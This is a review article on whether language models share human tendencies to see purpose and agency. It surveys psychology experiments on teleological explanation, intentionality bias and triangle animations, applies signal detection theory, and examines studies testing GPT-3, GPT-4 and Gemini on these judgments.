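# Whether language models inherit human biases toward seeing purpose and agency

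## Human tendencies to see purpose and agency

People often explain natural things by what they are for, read intentions into the movement of simple shapes, and suspect that someone arranged a pattern that chance could have produced. Psychologists have studied these habits since at least the 1920s, often by showing people short written items or films and counting how often they give answers that invoke purpose or intention. Researchers now give language models versions of the same items to find out whether the models share these habits. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of purposes and motives, so it would not be surprising if they picked up some of these habits.

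A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is after a given stretch of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In this stage, called pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train the base model further on sample instructions and responses, on human preferences between responses, and on rewards for good results. This produces the tuned model that people use.

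### Purposes for rocks and clouds

A purpose-based, or teleological, explanation accounts for a thing by what it is for, such as "it rains so that plants can grow". A mechanistic explanation would mention rising vapour and cooling droplets. Most educated adults accept purposes only for artifacts and parts of living things (chairs are for sitting, eyes for seeing). In the 1990s developmental psychologists disagreed about whether young children share this restriction. Frank Keil thought they do, and found that second graders preferred a purpose for a plant's green colour but a physical cause for an emerald's. Deborah Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, objected that Keil's purpose answers used phrases like "it helps there be more of them", which people ordinarily apply to living things. She ran a similar comparison using the neutral phrase "so that".

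In the first of her two studies, 16 undergraduates and 48 children (16 each from the first, second and fourth grades) looked at pictures of prehistoric animals, each paired with a nonliving thing from its habitat: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune or a green stone. The experimenter asked why the rocks were so pointy and offered two answers, a physical one (bits of stuff had piled up over a long time) and one that gave a purpose. Half of the participants heard a purpose that served the rock, which was that animals would not sit on it and smash it. The rest heard that an animal could scratch itself on the rock when it itched.

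The second study, with new participants, tested whether the children had treated the task as a game. Before the questions, the experimenter used pictures to explain how scientists think clouds form, and told everyone to try to think like a scientist. The table gives the share of trials on nonliving things in which each group chose the answer that gave a purpose. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Group | First study | Second study, after the cloud lesson |
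|---|---|---|
| First graders (about 7 years old) | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders (about 8) | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth graders (about 10) | 57% | 44% |
| Undergraduates | 11% | 11% |

The cloud lesson made no statistically reliable difference. The adults did accept some purposes. In the first study, they chose them in 81 percent of trials about an animal's body part when the purpose served the animal itself. Kelemen calls the children's broader habit "promiscuous teleology." Her groups were small and each person judged only four nonliving things, but the gap between second graders and adults exceeds 60 points in both studies, which is too large for a few unusual children to explain.

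Adults might have outgrown the habit, or they might only suppress it. In 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset tested the second possibility by asking undergraduates to judge whether statements were good explanations of why various things happen, under a tight time limit, a moderate one or none. Those under time pressure accepted significantly more purpose-based statements that science does not support. They made no more errors on the control statements, whereas haste that only made people careless would have raised errors on both kinds.

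Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, then used the method to test people who explicitly reject such explanations in their work. Physical scientists from top-ranked American universities, undergraduates, and members of the public of similar age to the scientists judged explanations true or false, some at speed and some without a time limit. The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations overall than either comparison group. But like the other groups, they accepted more when they had to answer quickly, while their accuracy on control items stayed high. A second study found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars. Long education therefore seems to lower the overall acceptance rate, with no measurable further effect from a career in physics or chemistry.

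The main dispute in this literature is over what people mean when they accept such a statement. Kelemen left two readings open. On the weaker one, a person who lacks an explanation uses the kind that works for spoons and cups as a stopgap, without any settled view about rocks. On the stronger one, children believe that some unspecified agent designed the natural world. She cited work by the psychologist Margaret Evans in which 6- to 8-year-olds from both fundamentalist and nonreligious homes were most likely to endorse the view that God made natural objects. That would tie purpose-based explanation to designer inference, the conclusion that someone made a thing for a reason.

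*Teleological reasoning about nature* (ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, 2013) offers a third reading, in which seeing purpose in nature need not be a mistake. "Clouds are for raining" can describe how clouds relate to animals, which need rain, from the animals' point of view. The paper raises two problems for the design reading. Infants already tell living beings from artifacts, so it is unclear why schoolchildren would confuse them. Indigenous adults with little Western schooling also often know more about their local ecology than most Western-educated adults do, yet the design reading treats their talk of purposes as a leftover error. The relational reading can be illustrated with a jay that nests in a pine tree, eats insects that harm it and spreads its seeds. Saying that the tree is for nesting describes one side of that dependence and does not imply a designer. The account predicts that people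 who reason this way will see several purposes in one thing, depending on whose needs they have in mind.

Kelemen's figures partly support each side. In her first study, fourth graders chose purposes that served animals in 69 percent of trials on nonliving things and purposes that served the thing itself in 44 percent, roughly what an ecological way of thinking would produce. Kelemen also mentioned popular ecological ideas as a possible cause. But first graders chose purposes that served animals less often than purposes that served the thing itself (63 percent against 78), and it is hard to attribute the belief that a rock is pointy for its own protection to ecological thinking. The forced choice between two sentences cannot show which explanation is right, because a belief in design, a sense of who needs what and the use of purpose as a stopgap explanation all lead to the same answer. A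 preference for explanations in which a thing's structure fits its supposed function may do so too.

### Intentions for triangles

Agency attribution means treating something as an agent with goals, beliefs or intentions. The classic demonstration is a short film from Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around and inside a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The large triangle repeatedly strikes the small one while the disc slips into the rectangle. Later the large triangle follows the other two around the outside, they leave the screen, and the large triangle hits the rectangle's walls until they break. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own list of scenes because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated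 to follow.

They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. They asked the first group, of 34, only to write down what happened. One viewer described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 viewers told a connected story. They told the second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people, so only the content of those answers is informative. The answers were strikingly similar. For the large triangle, 35 viewers used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half the group saw two men fighting over a woman. The third group, of 44, watched the film backwards, and their stories varied more. All but two again described human actions, but they were answering questions that already treated each shape as a person.

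Nearly all viewers told a story about Heider and Simmel's film, but that doesn't mean nearly all of them made an error. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of a movement lead to which interpretation, not how often viewers were wrong. For instance, viewers see a sudden impact as a fight, and two shapes that enter, move and leave together as allies. The study had no film of aimless motion for comparison. Heider and Simmel themselves describe a chase in the film, so a viewer who reports one has hardly made a mistake.

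The triangle clips named after the psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé supply the missing comparison. The standard set, as *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* (2020) describes it, has twelve clips of 34 to 45 seconds, in which a large red triangle and a small blue one move on a white background. There are four clips in each of three conditions:

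- In the mental-interaction clips, one triangle seems to act on the other's mind: it seduces, cheats, jokes or surprises.
- In the goal-directed clips the triangles dance together, chase, fight, or lead and follow, which takes goals but no guesswork about thoughts.
- In the random clips they bounce off the walls or drift about.

Viewers usually say or write what they think happened, and raters score the descriptions. *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation* (2025) gives each description 0 to 5 points for intentionality and 0 to 2 for appropriateness, plus one point if it mentions a mental state. *Motivation and social-cognitive abilities in older adults* (2019), which used a different set of 24 shorter clips, defines 0 on the intentionality scale as no purposeful action and 5 as one shape trying to manipulate the other. Some versions skip the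 free description, such as the brain-scanner version in *Neural Correlates of Theory of Mind in Autism Spectrum Disorder, Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2020), in which viewers picked the type of movement from a list.

A high intentionality score means different things for different clips. For a mental-interaction clip, it is good performance, and researchers who study social understanding count it that way. For a random clip, it is a false alarm, because the viewer has reported intention where there is none. An average across all twelve clips would mix good performance with false alarms.

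*Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019) reviews a common evolutionary explanation for why people so readily see agents. An ancestor who mistook a harmless noise for a hungry animal lost a little time, but one who failed to notice a real animal could be killed, so evolution would have favoured a mind that errs towards seeing agents. Language models did not evolve this way, so if they give the same answers as people, the cause must lie in their training.

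### Deliberate or accidental

The third line of work concerns acts by people, where the only doubt is whether the person meant to do them. Rosset (2008) proposed in *It's no accident* that adults have an intentionality bias, meaning that they assume by default that every act is deliberate and judge it accidental only after further thought. Her test sentences described things a person could do deliberately or accidentally, such as "He set the house on fire" or "She broke the vase", and participants decided which reading fit better. One group had 2.4 seconds for each sentence and the other had 5.

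The effect Eisenkoeck reports is modest. For ambiguous acts that usually happen by accident, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22 percent of the time and the other group 15 percent. For ambiguous acts that are usually deliberate, the shares were 66 and 69 percent, with no reliable difference. The evidence for a default is therefore the seven-point difference on the usually accidental acts, and even the hurried group called nearly four in five of those accidents. It is unclear how speed affected answers to the control sentences about plain accidents, because Eisenkoeck writes that the hurried group chose "on purpose" more often, but the accompanying table gives 2 percent for that group and 5 percent for the other.

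Rosset ran two further experiments that did not rely on time pressure. In one, people described the ambiguous acts in their own words, with no reminder that an accident was possible. They described the acts as deliberate significantly more often, even in the case of the broken vase. In the other, a memory test, people who had sorted 12 sentences into intentional and unintentional later remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had sorted them into pleasant and unpleasant. Rosset took this as a sign that judging an act unintentional requires more processing.

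Attempts to replicate the speed effect have had mixed results. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, found that hurried participants were no more likely to call ambiguous acts intentional, and that people responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts than to intentional ones. Eisenkoeck counts this as a partial replication because a difference appeared when both kinds of ambiguous sentence were analysed together. Her own online version, with 294 participants, found the effect again for the accident-prone acts. However, it excluded more people from the hurried group for missing too many trials, leaving 129 in that group and 165 in the other. Her other tests of the theory, which looked at age, cognitive ability and working memory load, did not support it. The speed effect is therefore probably real, but there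 is less support for Rosset's explanation that people automatically judge acts to be intentional and need slower thought to overrule that judgment.

Rosset herself pointed out that wording is a further complication. English speakers often mark an accident with a passive verb or the word "accidentally", so "She broke the vase" may already suggest intent. In 2014, the psychologists Moore and Pope tried to avoid this problem by using video. Their participants watched a finger strapped to a key and judged whether the person had pressed the key or a hidden pulley had pulled the finger down. All 24 clips showed the same movement, which was always caused by the pulley. Eisenkoeck reports that people judged an average of 64.2 percent of the clips intentional. People therefore show some of this tendency even when no wording suggests intent.

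Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found that judgments of intentionality depend on how an act is described. In the first of their five studies, 56 undergraduates read about a rich businessman who gives 10 million dollars to a school system for poor children, either freely or because a group has threatened to kill him unless he pays. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how intentionally he had performed concrete acts, such as writing the check, and abstract ones, such as helping the children. The threat lowered the average rating from 5.68 to 2.44 for the abstract descriptions, but only from 6.18 to 4.76 for the concrete ones, still above the middle of the scale. Monroe and colleagues concluded that people judge concrete acts intentional almost regardless of motive, as Rosset's theory predicts, but weigh motive and circumstance when the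 description names a larger goal. In some stories, morality also affects these judgments, as in the Knobe effect, where people call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one. The same reader can therefore seem strongly biased toward seeing intention when judging short concrete sentences and quite discriminating when judging a story about the same act.

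## What would count as a bias in a model, and where it could come from

The answer "clouds exist so that it can rain" gives a purpose to something that has none. Calling this a bias in a model could mean that the answer is false, that it reflects a human habit, or that it goes further than the evidence allows. An answer can be false without being biased in the other two senses, since it may not resemble human answers and may have been the best guess available.

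### Truth, human answers and evidence

Comparing a model with the truth requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers know them for the triangle clips, because they know which clips show aimless motion. Correct answers about purposes are harder to establish, since a sentence about what a thing is for can mean two things. Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, told 800 adults about objects that were made for one purpose but that a whole community now used for another, such as metal drinking straws now used as wind chimes. Some participants judged, on a scale from 0 to 7, whether a purpose explained why the objects look and feel as they do. They agreed more with the original purpose (4.92 on average) than with the new one (3.09). Others judged what the objects are for, and they slightly preferred the new purpose (4.36 against 3.88). People can evidently say what a thing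 is for without believing that this purpose explains it, which fits the relational reading of sentences such as "clouds are for raining". A test that counts every such sentence as an error will therefore overestimate bias.

Comparing a model with people shows whether it shares their habits, but little about whether either is right. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models saw non-existent patterns more strongly than people did. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues warn that tests designed for humans tend to make models look more human than they are. Many tasks have only one right answer, so an accurate model will agree with accurate people. A test built around human mistakes may also prevent a model from making other kinds. Kelemen's test, which offers a choice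 between two explanations of a pointy rock, has this limitation.

Finally, a model's answer can be compared with what a careful judge would conclude from the same information. "She broke the vase" contains no evidence about intent beyond the choice of words, so the best guess depends on how often people who break vases mean to. If most acts people write about are deliberate, "on purpose" is a sensible answer for an unfamiliar act, even when it is wrong. The best answer also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, as in the evolutionary account of why people see agents so readily.

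We can sometimes calculate what the careful judge would do. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. The odds that a text came from an AI are 1 to 4 under the first prompt and 4 to 1 under the second, a 16-fold increase. An ideal observer would therefore raise its log odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, giving the stated share too little weight, while five of the six tuned models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, giving it too much. The size of the shift also varied with the wording, and Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point that a sensible judge need not always match. The same calculation would work for triangle clips if the prompt stated how many of them were random.

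### Sensitivity and threshold

A raw count of "yes" answers mixes up how well a judge can tell real cases from empty ones and how readily it says "yes" to anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each clip gives the judge some amount of evidence for intention, with random variation, and that the judge answers "intended" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. A "yes" to a staged clip, in which the animator meant the triangles to seem purposeful, is a hit, and a "yes" to a random clip is a false alarm. Two numbers follow from the two rates:

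- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
- Threshold: c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of clip apart. A negative c means the judge leans towards "yes", and a positive c means it leans towards "no".

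Take two imaginary models and a set with equal numbers of staged and random clips:

| | "Intended", staged clips | "Intended", random clips | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Model B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

For model A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. d′ is the difference between them, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed. Both models get 70 percent of the clips right, but only A over-attributes intention, because its mistakes are mostly false alarms. B misses half of the staged clips, so someone who looked only at those clips would rate B the worse judge of intention, although its sensitivity is slightly higher than A's.

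Real models differ in this way too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two models that score almost the same (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely calls the tool even when it should, while the other calls it most of the time, often when it shouldn't. People can also combine real sensitivity with a lenient threshold. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, participants said they controlled a moving dot in 88 percent of the trials where they did control it and in 36 percent of those where they didn't.

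Whether A's threshold is a mistake depends on the mix of clips. If both kinds of error are equally bad and a share p of the clips is staged, the best threshold is c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′. With equal shares the best threshold is zero, so A answers "intended" too often. In the standard triangle set, eight of the twelve clips show purposeful movement, so the best threshold at A's sensitivity is about −0.63, and A answers "intended" slightly too rarely. A would report intention in 40 percent of the random clips in either case, but these false alarms look like poor use of the evidence only when the set is balanced.

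A negative c doesn't by itself show a bias about agents. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* found that believers in the paranormal weren't biased towards faces when they sorted ambiguous pictures into faces and houses, and suggested that earlier reports of this bias may have picked up a general readiness to say "yes". Tests of language models need similar controls. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "act". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was largely a preference for the word "no". The order of the options can also matter. One base model Laubrock tested labelled 89 percent of short chat messages as AI-written, but none when the two options were swapped.

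The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this with a slope that equals 1 when the assumption holds, and measured 0.77 to 0.87 for a base model but 0.52 to 0.63 for tuned ones. When the variation is unequal, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes with the threshold. A tuned model could then seem to have lost or gained sensitivity when only its threshold for saying "yes" had dropped, so comparing base and tuned models requires rates at several thresholds.

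### Four possible sources

**Imitation of the training text.** People write that the sun shines to keep us warm, and a network trained to continue their text may learn to write it too. The fullest argument for taking this seriously is in an earlier and longer paper by the same group, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They start from the problem that a model's training sets it, which is to predict the next word of internet text, and they express it with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

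P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the input fits a candidate output, and the second measures how common that output is as text, whatever the input. When several outputs fit, the most common one gets the highest probability. In principle, P(output) should not matter when only one answer is correct, as when a model decodes a cipher. But a network rarely learns the first factor perfectly, so some wrong answers keep a little probability and more common text still has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should look as if it computed these two factors, not that it does.

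Their experiments on five models and 11 tasks support this. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but 13 percent of the time when it was an improbable one. With an unfamiliar shift, it once decoded a sentence about a university founder as "To be or not to be". McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that later training on reasoning did not remove the effect in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did better than its predecessors on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable.

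A question such as "Why are rocks pointy?" allows many more answers than a cipher does, so the imitation argument suggests that a model will lean towards whichever kind of explanation is more common in similar text. This extends the argument beyond its evidence, since McCoy and colleagues tested puzzles with definite answers. It also leaves the direction of the bias open, because human text includes picture books in which the stars shine for the reader as well as geology textbooks, encyclopedias and psychology papers that describe promiscuous teleology as an error. A question in the style of a school exam probably resembles the textbooks most, so a model that imitates them closely might give fewer purposes than an average adult, though it should give more in a bedtime story. McCoy and colleagues counted how often different versions of Pig Latin occur in training text and found that accuracy,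 especially in encoding, tended to be higher for the more common versions. Counting how often people explain rocks and clouds by purposes and how often by mechanisms would turn the imitation argument into a definite prediction.

Whether a model inherits the human preference for purposes may depend on why people have it. If people favour purposes because the human mind learns them more easily than mechanisms, a network that learns differently might not share the preference, even after reading the same explanations. *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations* (Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise, 2018) tested whether purposes are easier to learn with 60 children, most of them 4 or 5 years old. An experimenter showed them five natural objects from an invented planet and gave a purpose for each (caves are dark so that animals can hide in them), a mechanism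 (caves have no holes for light to shine through) or no explanation. The children then explained new examples of the same five objects in their own words.

Children who had heard purposes gave an average of 3.20 purposes out of five, compared with 0.30 for children who had heard nothing. Those who had heard mechanisms gave 3.00 mechanisms, compared with 0.70. The gains of 2.90 and 2.30 did not differ reliably. On five unfamiliar things from Earth, such as a desert and a volcano, the gains were 0.70 for purposes and 1.00 for mechanisms. These also did not differ reliably, though only the gain for mechanisms was clearly above zero.

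The human preference therefore may not be a learning bias. It could reflect which explanations children happen to hear, and a model could pick it up from text. But with 20 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference, and Lombrozo and colleagues point out that even a weak bias can grow as it passes from person to person. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* also provides some evidence for a learning bias, linking adults' excess purpose-based thinking to how they learn associations between events rather than to a failure of reasoning.

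**Post-training.** If the people whose preferences guide this stage like answers that find a purpose in everything, the tuned model will give more of them. Developers also train models to respond as a helpful assistant, and a model in that role could develop a habit of looking for what somebody wanted. Post-training could just as well reduce the bias, since raters who reward scientific accuracy would discourage answers that assign unwarranted purposes. Laubrock's results make it hard to assume either direction. Post-training lowered the models' sensitivity to AI authorship by an average of 0.34, but it corrected the poor judgments that several base models made about negated statements, such as whether a city is not in China. McCoy and colleagues set this stage aside because pretraining is so much longer. That is a reasonable starting point, but a short stage of training can still change a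 narrow habit.

**Overextension of accurate learning.** A model could acquire a bias even from text that never wrongly attributes purpose. Most of what people write about is the work of agents, such as a letter, a planned journey or a chess move. A model that expects intention in these cases is right, and goes wrong only when it also expects intention in an accident or a drifting triangle. Unlike imitation, this can happen without anyone having written the error down. It can also happen without language. A domain-only system is trained on data from a single field, with no general human text. If such a system had seen only chess games between people trying to win, it might well continue a position produced by random moves as if both sides had a plan.

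**Leading prompts.** Asking a model what a rock is for, or what pattern a list of numbers follows, assumes that there is a purpose or a pattern, and a cooperative answer supplies one. People respond to such suggestions too. In *I see moving people*, expecting a walking figure biased what viewers detected in displays of moving dots, especially when the displays were noisy. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested how instructions affect a different judgment in models, whether to refuse a request, by varying the system prompt while keeping the requests the same. All 13 models had a lower threshold for refusing when the instructions stressed refusal than when they stressed answering (the average threshold, c, was 0.30 and 0.55 respectively). Sensitivity changed less, and less consistently. A leading question about purpose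 would probably act in the same way, raising both hits and false alarms.

The four sources predict different results when researchers vary the stage of training, the training text or the kind of system:

| Source of the bias | Base and tuned models | Changed training text | Domain-only system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The base model already has it | Fewer unwarranted purposes in the text weaken it | No bias |
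| Post-training | It appears or grows in the tuned model | New preference data change it; new pretraining text does little | No bias |
| Overextension | The base model already has it | More examples of accidents and aimless motion weaken it; removing false purposes does little | Bias if agents produced the data, as in chess; none if only physics did |
| Prompt | Both have it, the tuned model probably more | Little effect; neutral wording removes it | No bias, because there is no worded question |

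Finding the bias in a base model does not show whether it comes from imitation or overextension. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced the pattern of 32 other cognitive biases more to pretraining than to instruction data, but a similar result for this bias would leave both explanations open. Training a model on text with unwarranted purposes removed would separate them, as would training one only on the behaviour of agents. If the bias is stronger in the tuned model, post-training may have taught the model to favour explanations that cite purposes, or to go along with whatever the question assumes. If the gap between the base and tuned models closes when the question is neutral, the wording of the prompt is the more likely cause. The sources can also cancel out. A base model may learn the bias from stories and then lose it in post-training because raters prefer textbook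 answers, in which case a test of the tuned model alone would find no bias.

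## Written tests of purpose-based explanation

The simplest way to test a model for purpose-based explanation is to show it such an explanation and ask how good it is. *Mechanistic vs. Teleological Explanations in LLMs*, Kędra's bachelor's thesis from the University of Warsaw (June 2026), did this with two of Google's Gemini models and a set of fictional biological traits. The models strongly preferred mechanistic explanations, and Kędra concluded that they do not reproduce the human leaning towards purpose-based ones. Three years earlier, a study of OpenAI's GPT-3 found that the model gave more weight to purpose than to appearance or material when classifying things. The two results can both be right because the studies asked different questions.

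### Why some purposes convince

Kędra's experiments build on a theory of human judgment from Liquin and Lombrozo's *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (2018). People quickly reject the idea that animals grow fur because they need to smell things, but "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" sounds plausible even though it is also false. Liquin and Lombrozo proposed that people judge such statements by structure-function fit, or how well a thing's form suits the proposed function. Their opening example is the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar with a long, thin middle finger. Biologists explain the finger by its use in pulling grubs out of wood, but according to a local legend, the animal uses it to cut a blood vessel in sleeping people. The finger suits both functions, so fit is a useful clue but can't settle which explanation is true.

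Five experiments with 852 adults tested the idea. In the first, people rated how satisfying they found an explanation of one trait of an invented animal, such as the large paws of "yugrens". Every explanation mentioned natural selection, some in more detail than others, and half also gave the trait a function (large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground). People found the more detailed explanations more satisfying when no function was given, but detail made no reliable difference when one was. In the second experiment, people compared a more detailed explanation with a less detailed one on a scale from −3 to 3. On average they preferred the more detailed one by 1.53 points, but stating a function reduced this preference by 1.80 points compared with stating none. Even a vague remark that the trait "serves an important function" reduced it by 1.09.

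Another experiment varied the fit by telling some people that yugrens' large paws help them balance and others that the paws help them detect predators. Ratings of fit predicted better than ratings of how useful the trait or the function was which explanation people preferred. Liquin and Lombrozo then gave Kelemen's true-or-false statements to 171 adults, who accepted 52 percent of the purpose-based explanations that science does not support. Each extra point of fit on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 for people who had 4.2 seconds per statement and by about 2.1 for those with no time limit.

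Kędra tested four things in the Gemini models: whether they prefer purposes or mechanisms, whether a stated function makes them less sensitive to mechanistic detail, whether poor fit makes a purpose less appealing, and whether they distinguish an appealing function from an adequate cause. The models preferred mechanisms and responded to both fit and causal adequacy. The university has made only the abstract public, and it contains no figures, model versions or prompts. It also omits the result for the second question, so it is unclear whether a purpose distracts the models from the mechanism as it distracts people. Nor does it include the length or technicality of the explanations. If the mechanistic ones were longer or more technical, the models may have preferred them for that reason.

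Testing biology also limits what the result can show, because purposes are acceptable explanations of body parts. When asked why eyes exist, both children and adults typically prefer "so people and animals can see" to an answer about cells that combine to produce eyes. A model that prefers the answer about cells differs from people without either being mistaken, because both kinds of explanation are legitimate. Kędra's result is therefore evidence about which kind a model prefers, but little evidence about false alarms. A model could prefer to explain a yugren's paws by genes rather than balance and still wrongly accept that rain falls so that plants can grow.

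The models' sensitivity to fit makes that possibility more serious, because fit is the cue that leads people to accept false purposes. If causal adequacy also affects the models' judgments, as Kędra found, they may reject a purpose that fits well but did not cause the thing it is meant to explain. Testing models on statements like the one about trees and oxygen would show whether fit or causal adequacy has more influence.

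### Turning a chicken into a worm

The older study, *Teleological Essentialism* (Rose and Nichols, 2019), is about how people decide what kind of thing something is. In an earlier experiment, Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look like a skunk. Kindergartners called it a skunk, while older children and adults often judge by some property deeper than appearance. Many psychologists have held that this property is what the thing is made of. Rose and Nichols argued that it is what the thing is for. In their version, scientists operate on a bee until it looks like a spider. People call the result a bee if it still makes honey and a spider if it now spins webs.

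Zhang, She and colleagues (2023), in *You are what you're for*, wanted to know whether language alone could teach this way of sorting things. They tested GPT-3 and BLOOM, a large open multilingual model, both of which are now several generations old. The procedure had four steps:

1. They chose twelve things, four of each kind: nonliving natural things (lightning, cloud, sun, soil), living things (chicken, cow, worm, bat) and artifacts (bed, microwave, lotion, keychain).
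2. They asked GPT-3 ten times what the purpose of each thing was, and kept the most common answer. A chicken's purpose was to produce eggs, and a worm's was to help decompose organic matter.
3. They wrote stories in which scientists try to turn one thing into another of the same kind, such as a chicken into a worm. Afterwards the thing looks like either a chicken or a worm. Tests then show either that it still only produces eggs, or that it doesn't produce eggs and "only helped decompose organic matter".
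4. They asked the model whether the thing was now a chicken or a worm.

The revealing stories are those in which appearance and purpose disagree, such as when the creature looks like a chicken but does a worm's work. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that the model would name the new thing, averaged over all the stories. An effect of 1 would mean that the change always decided the answer.

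| Change to the thing | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: purpose | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| First experiment: appearance | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Second experiment: material | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Second experiment: appearance | 0.26 | 0.04 |

BLOOM's small effects are hard to interpret because it tended to ramble, and once Zhang and colleagues limited the length of its responses, they had to code most of them as "unsure". GPT-3's answers followed purpose closely. The effect was 0.31 larger for artifacts than for nonliving natural things, such as clouds and lightning. If the overall figure is a plain average of the three groups, the effects were roughly 0.97 for artifacts, 0.78 for living things and 0.66 for nonliving natural things.

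The third experiment put all three properties into the same story, partly to test an objection from Neufeld (2021), who argued that purpose matters to people only as a clue to what a thing is made of. If so, purpose should add nothing once the story states the material. GPT-3 still gave more weight to purpose than to material, by 0.74 for artifacts and 0.59 for living things. The difference was only 0.07 for nonliving natural things, which have no purpose but which people mistakenly explain by purpose in Kelemen's work. The overall result therefore comes mostly from artifacts and living things.

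Zhang and colleagues concluded that language may be enough to pass on the belief that things have essences, and that it seems to favour purposes as those essences. This conclusion is weaker for clouds and lightning, because "What is the purpose of a cloud?" is a leading question. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) discusses this problem for questions that contain a factual error, and asks whether a model should go along with the question or correct the mistake. A fairer test would first ask whether a cloud has a purpose, and would use the purpose the model gives in a story only if the model had said yes.

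The stories also don't mention purposes. They describe what the creature does, and writers often use "decompose organic matter" about worms but hardly ever about chickens. A model that had learned only which words go together would choose "worm" as well. Zhang and colleagues considered the possibility that GPT-3 was using purpose merely as a diagnostic sign, but rejected it because psychologists regard the transformation task as perhaps the best test of belief in essences. That is a reason to trust the task with people, who have ways of thinking about chickens other than word association, but word association is the obvious rival explanation for a language model. The wording also weakens appearance as a cue, because in ordinary English "the thing looked like a chicken" often hints that the thing is not a chicken. Zhang and colleagues thought that naming the animal made the cue strong.

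They gave their new stories only to the models, so there are no human answers to compare with the 0.80. They did compare an earlier GPT-3 model with the majority human answer in published experiments. It agreed in 75 percent of responses to Rose and Nichols's transformation stories, but in only 19 percent and 7 percent of responses in two sets of stories about animals raised by another species. Apart from a set in which an animal changed completely, the model agreed most with people when the stories themselves mentioned purposes or materials.

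### A mop that nobody meant to make

An object's function can mean what it does or what somebody made it to do, and only the second meaning involves a designer. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) used stories that separate the two. The stories, about a mop, a pencil and a whistle, came from a 2004 experiment by Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman that varied the object's origin, its physical structure, the user's goal and the user's action one at a time.

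In the normal mop story, Jane makes an object from thick cloth and a long stick to wipe up a spill. Later John finds it and presses the cloth against a spill. In the accidental version, Jane is pushing junk into a box with a stick when some cloth gets attached to the stick. The two fall to the floor as one object without her noticing, and John uses it the same way. A third version keeps Jane's intention but replaces the cloth with plastic bags. The table shows how far the average rating fell, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the normal story.

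| Question | People, accidental origin | People, wrong structure | GPT-4, accidental origin | GPT-4, wrong structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it appropriate to call the object a mop? | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Does the story illustrate the function of a mop? | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Did John probably wipe up the spill? | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

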